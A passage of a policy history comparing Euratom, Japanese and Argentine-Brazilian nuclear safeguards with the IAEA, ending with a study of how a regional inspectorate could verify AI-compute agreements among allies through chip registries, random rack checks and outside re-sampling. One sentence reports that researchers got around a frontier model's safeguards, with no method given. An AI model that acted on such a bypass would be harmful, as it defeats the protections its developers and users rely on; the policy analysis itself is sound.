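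Eight months before the large gap appeared at Dounreay, the inspectors saw that the accounts were unreliable, but they could not make the operator keep proper records in the meantime. Five of the eight sanctions concerned sites in Britain and France, where the IAEA inspects only selected plants. Euratom was the only outside inspectorate at many sites there, which is a strong argument for keeping it.

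The sanctions are much weaker evidence about deliberate diversion. The offenders in the cases described here were careless, and careless operators leave muddled records that inspectors can notice, whereas a government diverting plutonium would try to keep its records tidy. The European Commission did not find diversion at Lingen or Dounreay, and it said its 2006 warning to Sellafield made no finding that material was lost or diverted. The lack of such findings does not rule out skilful diversion, which could have left the same record.

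### One job, one person

On 28 April 1992 Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General, and António Cardoso e Cunha, the European commissioner responsible for Euratom, signed the New Partnership Approach, which replaced both observation and joint teams. Under its main rule, "one job, one person", the two organisations would no longer send two inspectors to do a task that one could do properly. Each would still draw its own conclusion, but they would share laboratories, buy common equipment, train inspectors together and, where possible, use cameras and automatic instruments in place of people.

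Thorstensen and Chitumbo describe the plan for an ordinary power reactor. Inspectors would check the full inventory once a year and make three shorter visits in between. A single inspector from either organisation could make a short visit. Euratom's inspector could install or remove the IAEA's sealed cameras. A device in each camera unit recorded where the unit had been, so the IAEA could check that Euratom had put it in the right place. Staff from both organisations then reviewed the pictures together in Luxembourg.

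The IAEA could therefore rely on a visit that none of its inspectors had attended. Blix had told the Board in 1992 that delegating the agency's tasks would be unacceptable, and whether this counts as delegation depends on the checks on Euratom's work. A Euratom inspector could alter a handwritten count of fuel assemblies more easily than the record from a sealed camera, and for work such as counting the agreement provides for "quality control measures", which could mean repeating some of it. The new approach relied more on the equipment and on these repeat checks than the old one had.

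IAEA inspection effort fell sharply.

| Plant | IAEA days a year before | IAEA days a year after |
|---|---|---|
| First MOX fuel plant | 650 | 330 |
| Second MOX fuel plant | about 410 | 290 |
| German low-enriched fuel plant | 450 | 65 |
| All plants under the agreement | about 3,000 | about 1,200 |

Some of the saving came about because two large plants had shut down and the first MOX plant was not fully operating, rather than from the new approach. The three plants listed account for 825 of the 1,800 days saved. The German plant is the clearest success, because the IAEA made only the visits its own criteria required and sent one inspector to most of them. At the second MOX plant, the two officials expected automatic equipment to bring the total down to 150 days. All these figures are for the IAEA, so they do not show whether Euratom saved anything.

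The IAEA used some of the time it saved in the new states of the former Soviet Union, where it had to set up inspections from scratch. Plant operators also benefited, because they no longer had to satisfy two inspectorates with different procedures.

### The gap that Iraq exposed

Iraq's secret weapons programme showed that IAEA inspectors had little right to look beyond what a state had declared, a problem that better teamwork could not solve.

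Euratom's inspections had the same limitation. If a member state had secretly built an enrichment plant and fed it with unreported uranium, the plant would not have been on either inspectorate's list. Having a second set of inspectors in the declared plants added little to the chance of finding it. Mildenstein notes that Euratom does not routinely use methods for finding undeclared work, such as testing the environment for traces of radioactive material.

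The IAEA first made the changes its existing agreements allowed. In 1992 it revised the rules on when and how states must provide the designs of nuclear plants. But it needed new legal powers to gain wider access. A committee of member states negotiated the Model Additional Protocol, which provided them, between July 1996 and April 1997, and the Board of Governors approved it in May 1997.

Rosenthal and colleagues describe the text as a compromise between states worried about costs to their industries and states that wanted a stronger agency. The IAEA had proposed that states report both imports and exports of specialised nuclear equipment, and that inspectors verify the reports. The final text requires routine reports only for exports and does not provide for systematic verification. It also leaves out "dual-use" items, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses.

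### The Additional Protocol in Europe

The Euratom version came into force on 30 April 2004, after every member state had ratified it. Under it, the Commission reports on uranium mines and on certain materials outside normal safeguards. Governments report on nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, on the manufacture and export of specialised equipment, and on their plans for the next ten years. The Commission and governments share responsibility for describing every building on a nuclear site.

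The Additional Protocol covers places that Euratom's own system does not, such as factories that make parts for enrichment centrifuges. Such a factory may never hold any uranium, so Euratom has nothing to account for there, but the government must declare it and the IAEA may ask to visit. The agency calls such visits "complementary access". This access also covers any place on a nuclear site, sometimes at less than two hours' notice, and lets inspectors take environmental samples at other locations they specify. Enriched uranium leaves traces that are hard to clean away, so a swab from a wall can reveal work missing from the accounts.

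On undeclared activity, Mildenstein calls the Community "a mere information broker" between its members and the IAEA. Some governments have delegated their reporting to the Commission, but that does not give Euratom's inspectors the IAEA's new powers. She sees a case for reading the Euratom Treaty more broadly, since it gives inspectors access to all places and people necessary for safeguards and its general aim is to prevent diversion. But she finds it equally plausible that the treaty does not extend that far, because its drafters did not design it to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Euratom's powers exceeded the IAEA's in most respects in 1958, but the IAEA now has wider powers over undeclared activity.

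A Portuguese case shows how the two sets of powers can work together. IAEA inspectors used complementary access at a nuclear research centre belonging to a Lisbon university institute and found nuclear material that was missing from the accounts. The centre had earlier reported the material as used up, discarded or sent to waste, but it was still on the site, badly stored. The IAEA passed on the information and took no enforcement action itself. The European Commission then issued a warning to the centre in *Commission Decision (Euratom) 2021/1802* (2021) and gave it three months to report on its corrections.

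Mildenstein presents this as proof that the systems complement each other. She is right about enforcement, because the Commission could order the centre to act, while the IAEA would have had to work through the Portuguese government. But Euratom's accounts had been wrong, and an outside inspector discovered the error. As in the Transnuklear affair, material had been removed from the accounts as waste, but this time one of the inspectorates had the right to look for it.

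### Britain's departure and the new regulation

Britain left Euratom on 31 January 2020, and Euratom's safeguards stopped applying there at the end of that year. The two now work together under a nuclear cooperation agreement. Half of the eight sanctions had concerned British sites, more than in any other member country. Britain's departure left France as the only member with nuclear weapons.

Euratom has also rewritten its rules for operators. A 2005 regulation replaced the one from 1976, and in December 2023 the European Commission sent the Council its *Proposal for a Council Decision approving a Commission Regulation (Euratom)* (2023) to replace the 2005 regulation. The resulting Regulation 2025/974 came into force on 6 July 2025. It extends reporting duties to more users of nuclear material and to sites for waste disposal and for dismantling old plants. It also encourages digital reporting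 and calls for more detail about material that would be more useful in a weapon.

The regulation promotes "safeguards by design", or planning for inspection before a plant is built. For example, an operator can leave room for cameras and measuring instruments in a new fuel store much more cheaply than it can add them later. The regulation also covers disposal and dismantling, which should help with the problem at Mol and in Portugal, where material went astray after people had stopped treating it as useful. But it binds operators in the Community and cannot settle Euratom's differences with the IAEA.

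### Who must be told before an inspection

The Additional Protocol also changed routine inspections. Once the IAEA is satisfied that a country has neither diverted declared material nor hidden any, it can move to "integrated safeguards", which combine the old and new powers and need fewer routine inspections. The EU energy commissioner Andris Piebalgs called them "less prescriptive, more customised", according to World Nuclear News' *Blanket EU nuclear safeguards deal*. The Commission paper *Implementation of Euratom Safeguards* reports that the change was complete in the Community's non-nuclear-weapon states by early 2010.

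The IAEA makes fewer visits in exchange for making some of them unpredictable. A plant that once expected an inspector every three months may now see one at any time. This is a sensible exchange, because an operator who does not know the date cannot borrow material in time to hide a shortage.

Unpredictable visits are hard to fit into a system built on joint planning. For one type of random inspection, Euratom must take part, but the IAEA gives only 24 to 48 hours' notice. Euratom keeps inspectors on standby, and Mildenstein writes that this works only if the IAEA provides extra information. There were 82 unannounced or short-notice inspections in the Community in 2020 and 62 in 2021, though these pandemic years may not be typical. Euratom carried out some of these inspections with the IAEA, at its request. IAEA inspectors also made some unannounced visits alone, without telling the Commission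 beforehand.

The Commission's legal case rests on the 1973 Protocol, which requires IAEA inspections to take place at the same time as Euratom's. Mildenstein, a Commission official, also warns against applying "one job, one person" so fully that Euratom is left out. She argues that the 1992 approach was a way of carrying out the 1973 agreement and cannot override it. A practical argument for the Commission's position is that separate IAEA visits could bring back the duplication the two organisations spent years removing.

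The IAEA can point to Article 84 of the same agreement, which allows unannounced inspections, and to the principle Blix set out in 1992 that the agency must have all the information it needs to reach an independent conclusion. Its practical argument is stronger than its legal one. If the IAEA has to inform Euratom first, more people know about the visit and it is less of a surprise. And a visit meant to rule out collusion between a government and Euratom officials is useful only if Euratom does not know about it in advance either. A small number of solo visits, chosen at random, would provide that check without bringing back the old double system.

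A related dispute concerns how the IAEA plans its work. The agency now draws up a "state-level approach" for each country, which takes account of the country's whole nuclear programme and other circumstances. In a 2007 IAEA paper that Mildenstein cites, Murakami and colleagues questioned how the partnership would fit with this kind of planning. Mildenstein thinks the two can coexist if the organisations revise some of their 1992 arrangements, but she doubts that a method designed for individual states suits a Community to which those states have transferred their safeguards powers. The new plans may use only measures that the existing agreements allow. Even so, they shift some influence to the IAEA, because Euratom negotiates every facility attachment, while the state-level approaches are internal IAEA documents.

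## 1975–2026: Whether other states obtained the same arrangement

In 1958 Sterling Cole predicted that other regions would want their own inspectorates once Euratom had one. Only Argentina and Brazil have since built one. Japan, which had no regional partners, obtained almost the same terms as Euratom by making them a condition of ratifying the NPT.

### Japan holds out for Euratom's terms

Japan first asked for equality with the nuclear powers. According to declassified papers described in The Japan Times' *U.S. clashed over IAEA inspections in 1960s* (2012), its government objected in 1969 that only countries without nuclear weapons would have to accept inspection. The United States resisted strongly, and Japan asked for the same treatment as Euratom instead.

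Japan repeated the demand when it signed the treaty on 3 February 1970. It said that before ratifying, it would consider whether its agreement with the IAEA put it at a substantial disadvantage to other parties, "especially the Euratom countries". *On Japan's Ratification of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (1975), an internal Foreign Ministry paper in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, records that in November 1973, seven months after Euratom signed its agreement, the IAEA accepted in principle that Japan would have the same inspection methods and workload as Euratom. In return, Japan had to organise a proper system of accounting and control.

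Like Euratom's members, Japan negotiated before it ratified, so that the treaty's deadline could not start running, and it called the talks "preliminary" for that reason. But it had less to withhold than they did, because almost all its nuclear material was already under IAEA safeguards through agreements with its suppliers. The ministry expected inspections under the NPT to be simpler and to protect industrial secrets better. It also worried that the United States might suspend deliveries of enriched uranium if Japan stayed out of the treaty.

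The demand for equality explains only part of the delay. The ministry had its agreement in principle in 1973 and wanted to ratify before the treaty's review conference in May 1975, but Japan ratified only in June 1976, according to the country's Nuclear Material Control Center (NMCC). The documents in The Japan Times' *Japan refused to promise NPT passage in '73 statement with U.S* (2008) suggest another reason: the government did not want to upset members of the ruling party who favoured a Japanese bomb. The ministry replied to them that Japan could not realistically arm itself in the near future and could leave the treaty on three months' notice in an emergency. In Japan, as in West Germany, complaints about inspection were probably useful to politicians who disliked the treaty itself.

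### What a single country received

Japan and the IAEA signed their agreement on 4 March 1977. Under Article 3, reproduced in the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement of 4 March 1977* (1978), Japan must maintain a "National System of Safeguards" that verifies nuclear material independently of the operators' accounts. The IAEA then verifies that system's findings, with independent measurements. The wording closely follows Euratom's, except that the IAEA must take account of the system's "technical effectiveness" rather than simply its effectiveness.

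The Protocol in the *Agreement Between the Government of Japan and the International Atomic Energy Agency* copies the most valuable concession in Euratom's Protocol almost word for word. IAEA inspectors come at the same time as Japan's inspectors and must rely on observing them whenever that is enough for a routine inspection. As in Euratom's Protocol, the agreed estimates of IAEA inspection days are the maximum under normal conditions.

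Japan's terms are slightly stricter in several places:

- The limit on IAEA days holds only if Japan's inspectors achieve their "technical objective" at a plant. Euratom has to put in the agreed effort, but its Protocol does not mention results.
- The written arrangements must include examples of work that the IAEA will do for itself.
- The IAEA alone decides when material is so diluted or used up that safeguards can end. In the Euratom states, the two organisations decide together.
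- Japan's Protocol does not let it block extra work on a physical inventory, as Euratom can.

Japan did better than Euratom in one respect. Article 2 of the Protocol entitles Japan to treatment "not less favourable" than the IAEA gives any other state or group of states, provided the National System is as independent and technically effective as the system Japan wants to match. On that condition, Japan could claim any easier terms the IAEA later offered Euratom.

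That condition is hard to apply because "functional independence" can mean independence from the plant operators or from any single government. In the IAEA's 1971 model, it means only independence from the operators, which a government ministry can have. Euratom's inspectors could also claim independence from any single government, but Japan's work for the government that the IAEA is checking. If that government wanted to divert plutonium, the IAEA could be observing measurements made by the government's own employees.

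The State Department's 1958 distinction between multinational and national inspectors did not hold once Japan, another large industrial country, refused to ratify without equal terms. The IAEA still kept its right to independent measurements in Japan. It needed that right more there than in Belgium or Italy, where Euratom's inspectors at least did not work for the national government.

### Argentina and Brazil open their plants to each other

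In the 1980s Argentina and Brazil were rivals with uranium enrichment programmes, and neither belonged to the NPT. The IAEA inspected only the plants and materials there that particular agreements covered. Marco Marzo, a Brazilian officer of the two countries' joint inspectorate, described how this changed when he gave a talk in the mid-1990s. The Institute for Science and International Security published the talk as *Afternoon Session*.

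Argentina and Brazil began by visiting each other's enrichment plants. In 1987 a Brazilian delegation saw Argentina's plant at Pilcaniyeu, and a few months later Argentine specialists saw Brazil's centrifuges at Iperó. In July 1990 the governments asked their technical staff to design a common accounting system. The staff assumed that each country's nuclear energy commission would inspect the other country, without a new organisation or the IAEA.

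At Foz do Iguaçu that November, the two governments announced the common system, reciprocal inspections and talks with the IAEA, according to the chronology in Nuclear Engineering International's *Agreement on Cooperation for the Development and Application of the Peaceful Uses*. They exchanged lists of plants and material in January 1991 and started provisional inspections before they had a treaty. They signed one on 18 July, and it took effect on 12 December, according to the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC, 2004). The treaty bans nuclear weapons in both countries and sets up ABACC, with headquarters in Rio de Janeiro.

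Argentina and Brazil have equal roles in ABACC. Each country appoints two of the four members of ABACC's governing commission. An Argentine and a Brazilian share each technical area, and the top post alternates between the two countries every year. When Marzo spoke, there were about 70 inspectors, half from each country. ABACC called them up from laboratories, power stations and government offices when it needed them, and their own governments went on paying their salaries.

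Argentines inspect Brazilian plants, and vice versa. A team usually paired a safeguards specialist, who concentrated on the books and measurements, with a specialist in that type of plant, who was more likely to notice an undeclared change in the equipment. Laboratories followed the same rule, so samples from Brazil went to Argentina for analysis.

ABACC took this furthest in its unannounced inspections of a Brazilian enrichment plant on a navy base, which began in 1995. Marzo, as a Brazilian, would learn only that a visit was likely within the next month. His Argentine colleague chose the date and arranged the rest. The operator could delay the inspectors at the gate for no more than two hours. Euratom's inspectors belong to a common staff and are supposed to set their nationality aside, whereas ABACC relies on its inspectors' loyalty to their own countries. Marzo thought ABACC's inspectors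 took pride in representing their countries, and they also had reason to be thorough because a bomb in the other country would threaten their own.

Like Euratom's system, ABACC's works best against a government cheating alone. If both members cheated together, ABACC would have no third member to object.

ABACC also lacks Euratom's direct power over operators. Plants report to their national authority, which reports to ABACC, which reports to the IAEA. When one operator refused to give inspectors some information, ABACC could not fine the company or go to court. ABACC's Secretary General faxed the four commissioners, the matter went up through a foreign minister to the country's president, and ABACC had the information within a week. That was quicker than the IAEA's Board would have been, but it depended on a president who wanted the arrangement to succeed. Marzo admitted he did not know what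 would happen if relations between the two countries worsened.

### The agreement with the IAEA

Argentina, Brazil, ABACC and the IAEA signed a four-party agreement in Vienna on 13 December 1991, one day after the bilateral treaty took effect. The technical staff had based their common system on the IAEA's older rules and had to rewrite it to fit the 1971 model. Brazil's Congress did not approve the agreement until 1994, and the delay gave ABACC time to train its people. ABACC inspections rose from 11 in 1992 to 186 in 1994.

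Article 2 of the *1991 Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil* (Centre for International Law, 1991; INFCIRC/435) resembles the Euratom and Japanese clauses in that the IAEA verifies the findings of the common system and makes independent measurements. But the Protocol's opening article requires ABACC and the IAEA each to reach their "own independent conclusions", and the Protocol does not require the IAEA to watch ABACC's inspectors instead of inspecting for itself. The agreed estimates of IAEA inspection days are the "actual" effort at a plant under normal conditions, not the "actual maximum" as in the other two Protocols. Argentina and Brazil did obtain a promise, like Japan's, that they would be treated no less favourably than any comparable state or regional system.

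The agreement also covers more than Euratom's, since it applies to all nuclear activities and not only peaceful ones. This is why inspectors can enter a navy base. If either country uses nuclear material to power a submarine, "special procedures" replace the normal ones, whereas in the Euratom states safeguards would stop applying during the military use. The difference may turn out to be small, because the agreement leaves most of these procedures to later negotiation and protects classified information about the activity.

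The IAEA probably held out for more freedom because, in 1991, its joint review with Euratom had found their arrangement wasteful and Iraq's secret nuclear programme had come to light. Argentina and Brazil were also in a different position from Japan or West Germany, because they wanted to convince the outside world that they had given up the bomb. An agreement that kept IAEA inspectors at a distance would not have done that.

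ABACC and the IAEA worked together badly at first. Marzo complained that five or six inspectors might crowd into a small laboratory holding a few kilograms of natural uranium. The IAEA's staff insisted on bringing their own measuring instruments from Vienna to stay independent, but borrowed ABACC's when theirs broke. Marzo blamed the IAEA's reluctance to coordinate on its long and difficult experience with Euratom. The Euratom precedent may therefore have made such a partnership harder to run, even if it also made one easier to request.

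### Can ABACC replace an Additional Protocol?

Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998, and the four-party agreement served as the basis for inspection. According to a 2010 review by Rosenthal and colleagues, however, in March 2009 they were among only six non-nuclear-weapon states in the treaty with more than one nuclear facility and no Additional Protocol. The others were Algeria, Egypt, Iran and Mexico. An Additional Protocol lets the IAEA look for undeclared work, and supporters of ABACC argue that neighbours who inspect each other already do this.

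The argument has some merit. ABACC once asked to see a large reprocessing plant near Buenos Aires that Argentina had abandoned during construction. Argentina had no duty to report on the plant because it held no nuclear material. ABACC's inspectors still gained access and found parts of it already dismantled. Marzo also pointed out that the specialists in both countries were few and knew one another, and that most worked for ABACC in some way. A secret project would have had to recruit from the same small group.

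But these practices are not legal rights. Marzo could not name an article that entitled ABACC to follow up a press report of suspicious activity, though he was sure it would get access if it had a good reason. He also expected both countries to refuse the IAEA a visit to a factory that made centrifuges, which is the kind of place an Additional Protocol opens to inspectors. Euratom's members accepted an Additional Protocol even though their inspectorate has much stronger legal powers than ABACC, so it is difficult to see why the weaker regional system should excuse its members from one.

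Brazil won a partial victory in June 2011, when the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their export rules, decided that a regional system could meet its safeguards condition for buying enrichment and reprocessing technology until the buyer had an Additional Protocol. Brazil has treated this as recognition that its existing agreement gives equivalent guarantees, but the decision concerns trade and gives IAEA inspectors no new access. The dispute appears unresolved. Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2018(4) Cooperation with the IAEA* (2018) still listed Brazil among the countries that consider an Additional Protocol important but voluntary.

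### Why other regions use the IAEA directly

No other region has set up a permanent nuclear inspectorate. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, lists five treaties that create nuclear-weapon-free zones, covering Latin America, the South Pacific, Southeast Asia, Africa and Central Asia. All of them rely mainly on international inspectors. Latin America, where Cole expected a "Latinatom", moved away from regional inspection in 1992, when the members of its zone amended their treaty to leave special inspections to the IAEA alone.

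Cost is probably the main reason. Nearly all the countries in these zones must already accept IAEA inspectors under the NPT, and most have few plants to inspect. ABACC's annual budget in the mid-1990s was $3.5 million, excluding its inspectors' salaries. It carried out 144 inspections in 1995, many of them at small research sites, which works out to about $24,000 each. A group of countries with two or three research reactors between them would get very little for that money.

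Most members of these zones also do not particularly fear a neighbour's bomb. Where that fear is strong, as between India and Pakistan or between Israel and its neighbours, governments have been unwilling to let each other's inspectors in. Marzo gave his talk to an Israeli audience, but nothing like ABACC followed in the Middle East.

### How far the precedent spread

| | Euratom | Japan | Argentina and Brazil |
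|---|---|---|---|
| Number of states | Seven when they signed in 1973, more since | One | Two |
| Legal power over operators | Direct, with sanctions | Direct, under national law | Through the two governments |
| Mutual distrust among members | Strong in 1957, mainly towards West Germany | None, since there is only one member | Strong at first, and built into the inspections |
| IAEA's right to measure for itself | Yes, but it must rely on observation where that is enough | Almost the same as Euratom | Yes, with no duty to rely on observation |

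Cole correctly predicted that other states would cite Euratom, but he overestimated how many would obtain the same arrangement. Japan gained Euratom's main privilege. Argentina and Brazil adopted the idea of a regional inspectorate, but without the rule that confined the IAEA to observing.

Japan succeeded because it had a large nuclear industry, had signed but not yet ratified the NPT, and could run a competent inspectorate. Few countries have had all three advantages, and a country can use ratification as leverage only once. Now that almost every country has joined the NPT, hardly any can still offer to ratify in exchange for better terms. India, Israel and Pakistan could, but they stay outside the treaty to keep their nuclear weapons, so lighter inspection is unlikely to persuade them to join.

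The promises of equal treatment give the IAEA another reason to refuse new concessions, because Japan, Argentina and Brazil could claim whatever it granted to another state or group. A group that wanted its own inspectorate today could still set one up as Argentina and Brazil did, but its members would have to pay for a second set of inspectors, and the IAEA would keep its full right to make its own measurements.

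## 2023–2026: Regional inspection as a model for AI agreements among allies

Since 2023 academics, companies and public figures, including the Pope and the UN Secretary-General, have called for an "IAEA for AI". Some later proposals start with a group of allies instead of the whole world, which makes Euratom a closer precedent than the IAEA. Euratom's experience fits a group of middle-sized countries fairly well, but it fits an alliance led by the United States less well because most of the sites that needed inspecting would be in the United States.

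The proposals concern frontier AI, the most capable models at any given time. Developers train these models in large data centres, often for months, on tens of thousands of specialised chips or more. The finished model is a set of numbers called weights, and anyone who obtains them can copy them.

### Who would inspect, and what they would look at

The Cambridge researcher Belfield (2024) sets out the fullest plan for allies in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Under the plan, an International AI Agency would write common safety and security standards and check that countries applied them. Members of a "Secure Chips Agreement" would refuse to sell large numbers of advanced chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant, much as the NPT restricts nuclear supplies. The United States and its allies might later train frontier models together. Belfield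 thinks the agency would probably consist of American allies without China, because of the rivalry between the United States and China, Chinese objections to American export controls on chips, and fear of espionage.

Other plans start with different groups of countries. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by two rivals, the United States and China, that would limit the scale of training, track chips and verify how their owners use them. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes a research partnership of "bridge powers", mid-sized economies that would build frontier models together.

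Belfield puts inspection of data centres last, after a period of remote monitoring. Inspectors would check only randomly chosen chips or racks (the cabinets that hold them) for tampering with the monitoring features, so they would learn little about a company's methods. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for AI counterparts to 24 of the IAEA's tools. She suggests a confidential list of all the hardware in a data centre as the counterpart to a nuclear plant's physical inventory. She rates this as hard to achieve at present because no central body could demand such lists. A regional inspectorate could be that body, which is one of the better arguments for creating one.

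In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, researchers in a project at Uppsala University, studied 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015 to consider who should carry out inspections. Treaties between two states relied on the parties to inspect each other 95 per cent of the time and on an institution's inspectors 5 per cent of the time. Treaties with more members used an institution's inspectors 47 per cent of the time. The researchers conclude that an AI treaty with many members needs its own inspectorate, which would monitor continuously and visit sites mainly to follow up anomalies. However, their figures show only what governments chose, not which choice worked better.

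Belfield's paper, the Uppsala study and the main text of Krawec's article all draw on the IAEA, but none discusses Euratom. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, cites the European Coal and Steel Community, from which Euratom grew, as a case of states pooling resources in a matter of vital interest. The detailed comparison with Euratom that follows therefore does not come from these proposals.

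### An allied inspectorate with an outside check

The United States, Britain, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and several other countries could agree to inspect one another's large data centres. Operators would report their stocks of advanced chips directly to a joint inspectorate, as nuclear plants report to Euratom, and chip makers would report their sales. Belfield thinks a basic registry could start with reports from only six companies. If the makers reported sending 50,000 chips to a site in Texas and the operator reported having 48,000, an official could spot the discrepancy without visiting the site.

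Chips are easier to account for than loose plutonium because they come in whole units, so measurement error cannot hide a loss. But chips fail and become obsolete, and an operator could write off working ones as scrap. Nuclear material left the accounts as waste at Mol and in Portugal, so inspectors under an AI agreement would have to watch disposal as well.

Teams from other member countries would visit, choose racks at random, compare serial numbers with the registry and test the monitoring features. Belfield describes one possible feature, in which an auditor sends a cryptographic challenge to a randomly chosen chip. A chip that answers late may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns that the chip is busy but not what it is computing.

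After the allied teams filed their results, an outside body would re-check part of their work on China's behalf. It would pick some of the inspected racks at random and test them again with its own instruments. Its staff would come from countries that both sides accepted. It would report to a board that included Chinese members, and would tell them only whether it could confirm the allies' findings. No Chinese official would need to enter an American data centre. This arrangement follows the two-layer sampling of the 1973 agreement, with the allies in Euratom's role and the outside body in the IAEA's.

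A light re-check works best when cheating has to be extensive, and a secret frontier training run may have to be. Suppose the bloc has a million advanced chips and uses 100,000 of them for a forbidden run, which its inspectors conceal. About a tenth of their results would then be false. The chance that 30 random re-checks catch at least one false result is

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96

or 96 per cent. If better algorithms made the same run possible on 10,000 chips, only one result in a hundred would be false, and the chance would fall to 26 per cent. The outside body would need about 300 re-checks to bring it back to 95 per cent. Harack and colleagues deliberately plan for this difficulty. They assume that algorithms may improve rapidly and that developers will be able to spread one training run over many small data centres.

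Neither layer would find a data centre missing from the list. For now, the largest sites are hard to hide. Belfield estimated that a leading training run in 2030 could need five gigawatts, as much as the largest nuclear power stations produce. Harack and colleagues note that governments can already broadly track one another's investment in computing and power supply. If training does spread to small sites, it will also become easier to hide.

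### How far Euratom's conditions hold

Euratom could keep accounts of nuclear material because the material is measurable and anything taken from a store leaves a shortfall. Chips can be tracked the same way, and few firms make them. Belfield reports that each sensitive item on the nuclear suppliers' list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain depend on one to three. But someone who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory would show nothing missing. An inspectorate could therefore keep accounts of chips but not of models, and its best chance to control a dangerous model would come before or during training.

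Judging what chips are doing is harder than counting them. Inspectors can measure the difference between highly enriched uranium and power-station fuel, whatever the owner declares, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that the same cluster of chips can train both medical models and cyberweapons. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) distinguishes physical from cognitive verification and warns that an "IAEA for AI" could copy the agency's form without the knowledge that supports it.

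Belfield answers this kind of objection by arguing that training, unlike the finished model, is a physical process that inspectors can monitor, much like enrichment. Harack and colleagues judge that nobody could verify rules on data-centre computing today, but that five years of serious effort would probably make it possible. Data centres would need special verification hardware, and the parties would need a shared data centre, which both had examined, to run checks without exposing secrets. This forecast depends on money and political will. Euratom's inspectors could weigh and analyse uranium from the start, but an AI inspectorate founded now would have to begin by counting hardware and add the other checks once the technology was ready.

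Euratom's test of declared use has some appeal for AI agreements because inspectors would not have to decide which models are dangerous. Operators would declare the purpose of each large training run, and inspectors would check that the chips were doing that and nothing else. But Euratom can often disprove a false declaration by finding uranium in the wrong place, while the location of chips doesn't show what program they are running.

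Legal power over firms is the condition most clearly missing. Belfield relies mainly on withholding chips, which is a serious threat to a country that imports them because chips go out of date within a few years and a buyer cannot rely on a stockpile. The threat is weaker against the United States, whose companies design the leading chips. Its allies control other parts of the supply chain, including Dutch chip-making machines and Taiwanese factories. Belfield doubts they could use this to build a rival project, partly because the East Asian allies depend on the United States for their defence.

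In his joint project, the US government would make the main decisions, the data centres would be on American soil, and American agencies would run their security. This may be the only version Washington would accept, but allied inspectors would depend on those agencies to reach the chips. Under Euratom's rules, a government's escort is not allowed to delay an inspector, and a court can order entry within three days.

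The Six also distrusted one another, as today's allies do, though over different things. *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes unprecedented concern in Europe about whether the United States is still a credible guarantor of its security. Such doubts might lead European governments to ask to see inside American data centres, but they do not obviously give inspectors a reason to report American violations to China. In 1957 France feared a German bomb more than it feared embarrassing West Germany, whereas allies who all want to stay ahead of China would share an interest in keeping quiet about a secret training run, the kind of collusion Euratom was least able to rule out.

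Inspections in an American-led bloc would also be uneven, with foreign inspectors mostly visiting American sites and American inspectors having much less to visit in return. The *Blueprint* puts the US share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75 per cent, China's at 15 per cent and the EU's at 5 per cent. In Euratom, by contrast, Belgium, West Germany and Italy each had plants that the others wanted to see.

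Euratom's founders depended on an outside supplier, and their hope of buying American fuel pushed them towards strict inspection. In a bloc that includes the United States, the main chip supplier is a member and needs nobody's permission. The bridge powers' position is closer to that of the Six, because they would have to buy American chips. Washington would want assurance that none reached China, which a joint inspectorate could provide.

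Allies in such an agreement would also share Belgium's 1967 worry about being cut off. In mid-2026 the US government used an export control directive to suspend access to two Anthropic models, after researchers had found a way around one model's safeguards. It later fully restored access to one model and restored access to the other for a limited group. Allied reactions were mixed, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, because Washington had shown that it could cut off frontier AI at once. Such a bloc would also hold only a small share of the world's chips, so it could tell China little about the developers China most feared.

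Finally, the Soviet Union could insist on outside checks of Euratom because the United States wanted it in the NPT. China would have similar leverage if the allies wanted it to limit its own AI, since it could withhold consent, as the five Euratom states withheld ratification. But the Soviet Union demanded inspection of countries without nuclear weapons while refusing it at home. The United States and China both have frontier developers, so neither could easily demand inspection without accepting it. The NPT left the superpowers' own weapons programmes uninspected, and copying that arrangement would exempt the American and Chinese data centres, which matter most.

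### What governments were planning in late 2026

Britain had the most prominent official plan. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he would use the country's 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. It has four aims, as set out by the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026):

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in
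- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check how developers manage the risks
- the public can be confident that AI serves good ends and stays out of the hands of bad actors

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, is to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The announcement calls for companies to be transparent and offers them independent evaluation, but it does not propose inspecting data centres or counting chips. The phrase "independent experts can check" could mean anything from reading a company's report to testing its models on site. The negotiators of 1968 left a similar question open, and Euratom and the IAEA took years to settle it plant by plant.

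The Compact is also not a plan for a bloc. The G20 includes both the United States and China, and Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs both on board. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), the government wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated domestic law. Euratom took the opposite order. It had been carrying out inspections for years by the time the superpowers were drafting the NPT, so its members had a system to defend and some expertise to bargain with.

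The United States has been building coalitions of allies around the supply of AI. The consultancy white paper *Verifying The Stack* (Alvarez & Marsal, 2026) cites two recent proposals, the Pax Silica framework and the MATCH Act, as signs that Washington is looking beyond export bans to lasting networks of partners. The countries in such a network could form a joint inspectorate, much as Euratom combined inspection with cooperation on nuclear industry, but a shared supply policy does not by itself give inspectors access to data centres.

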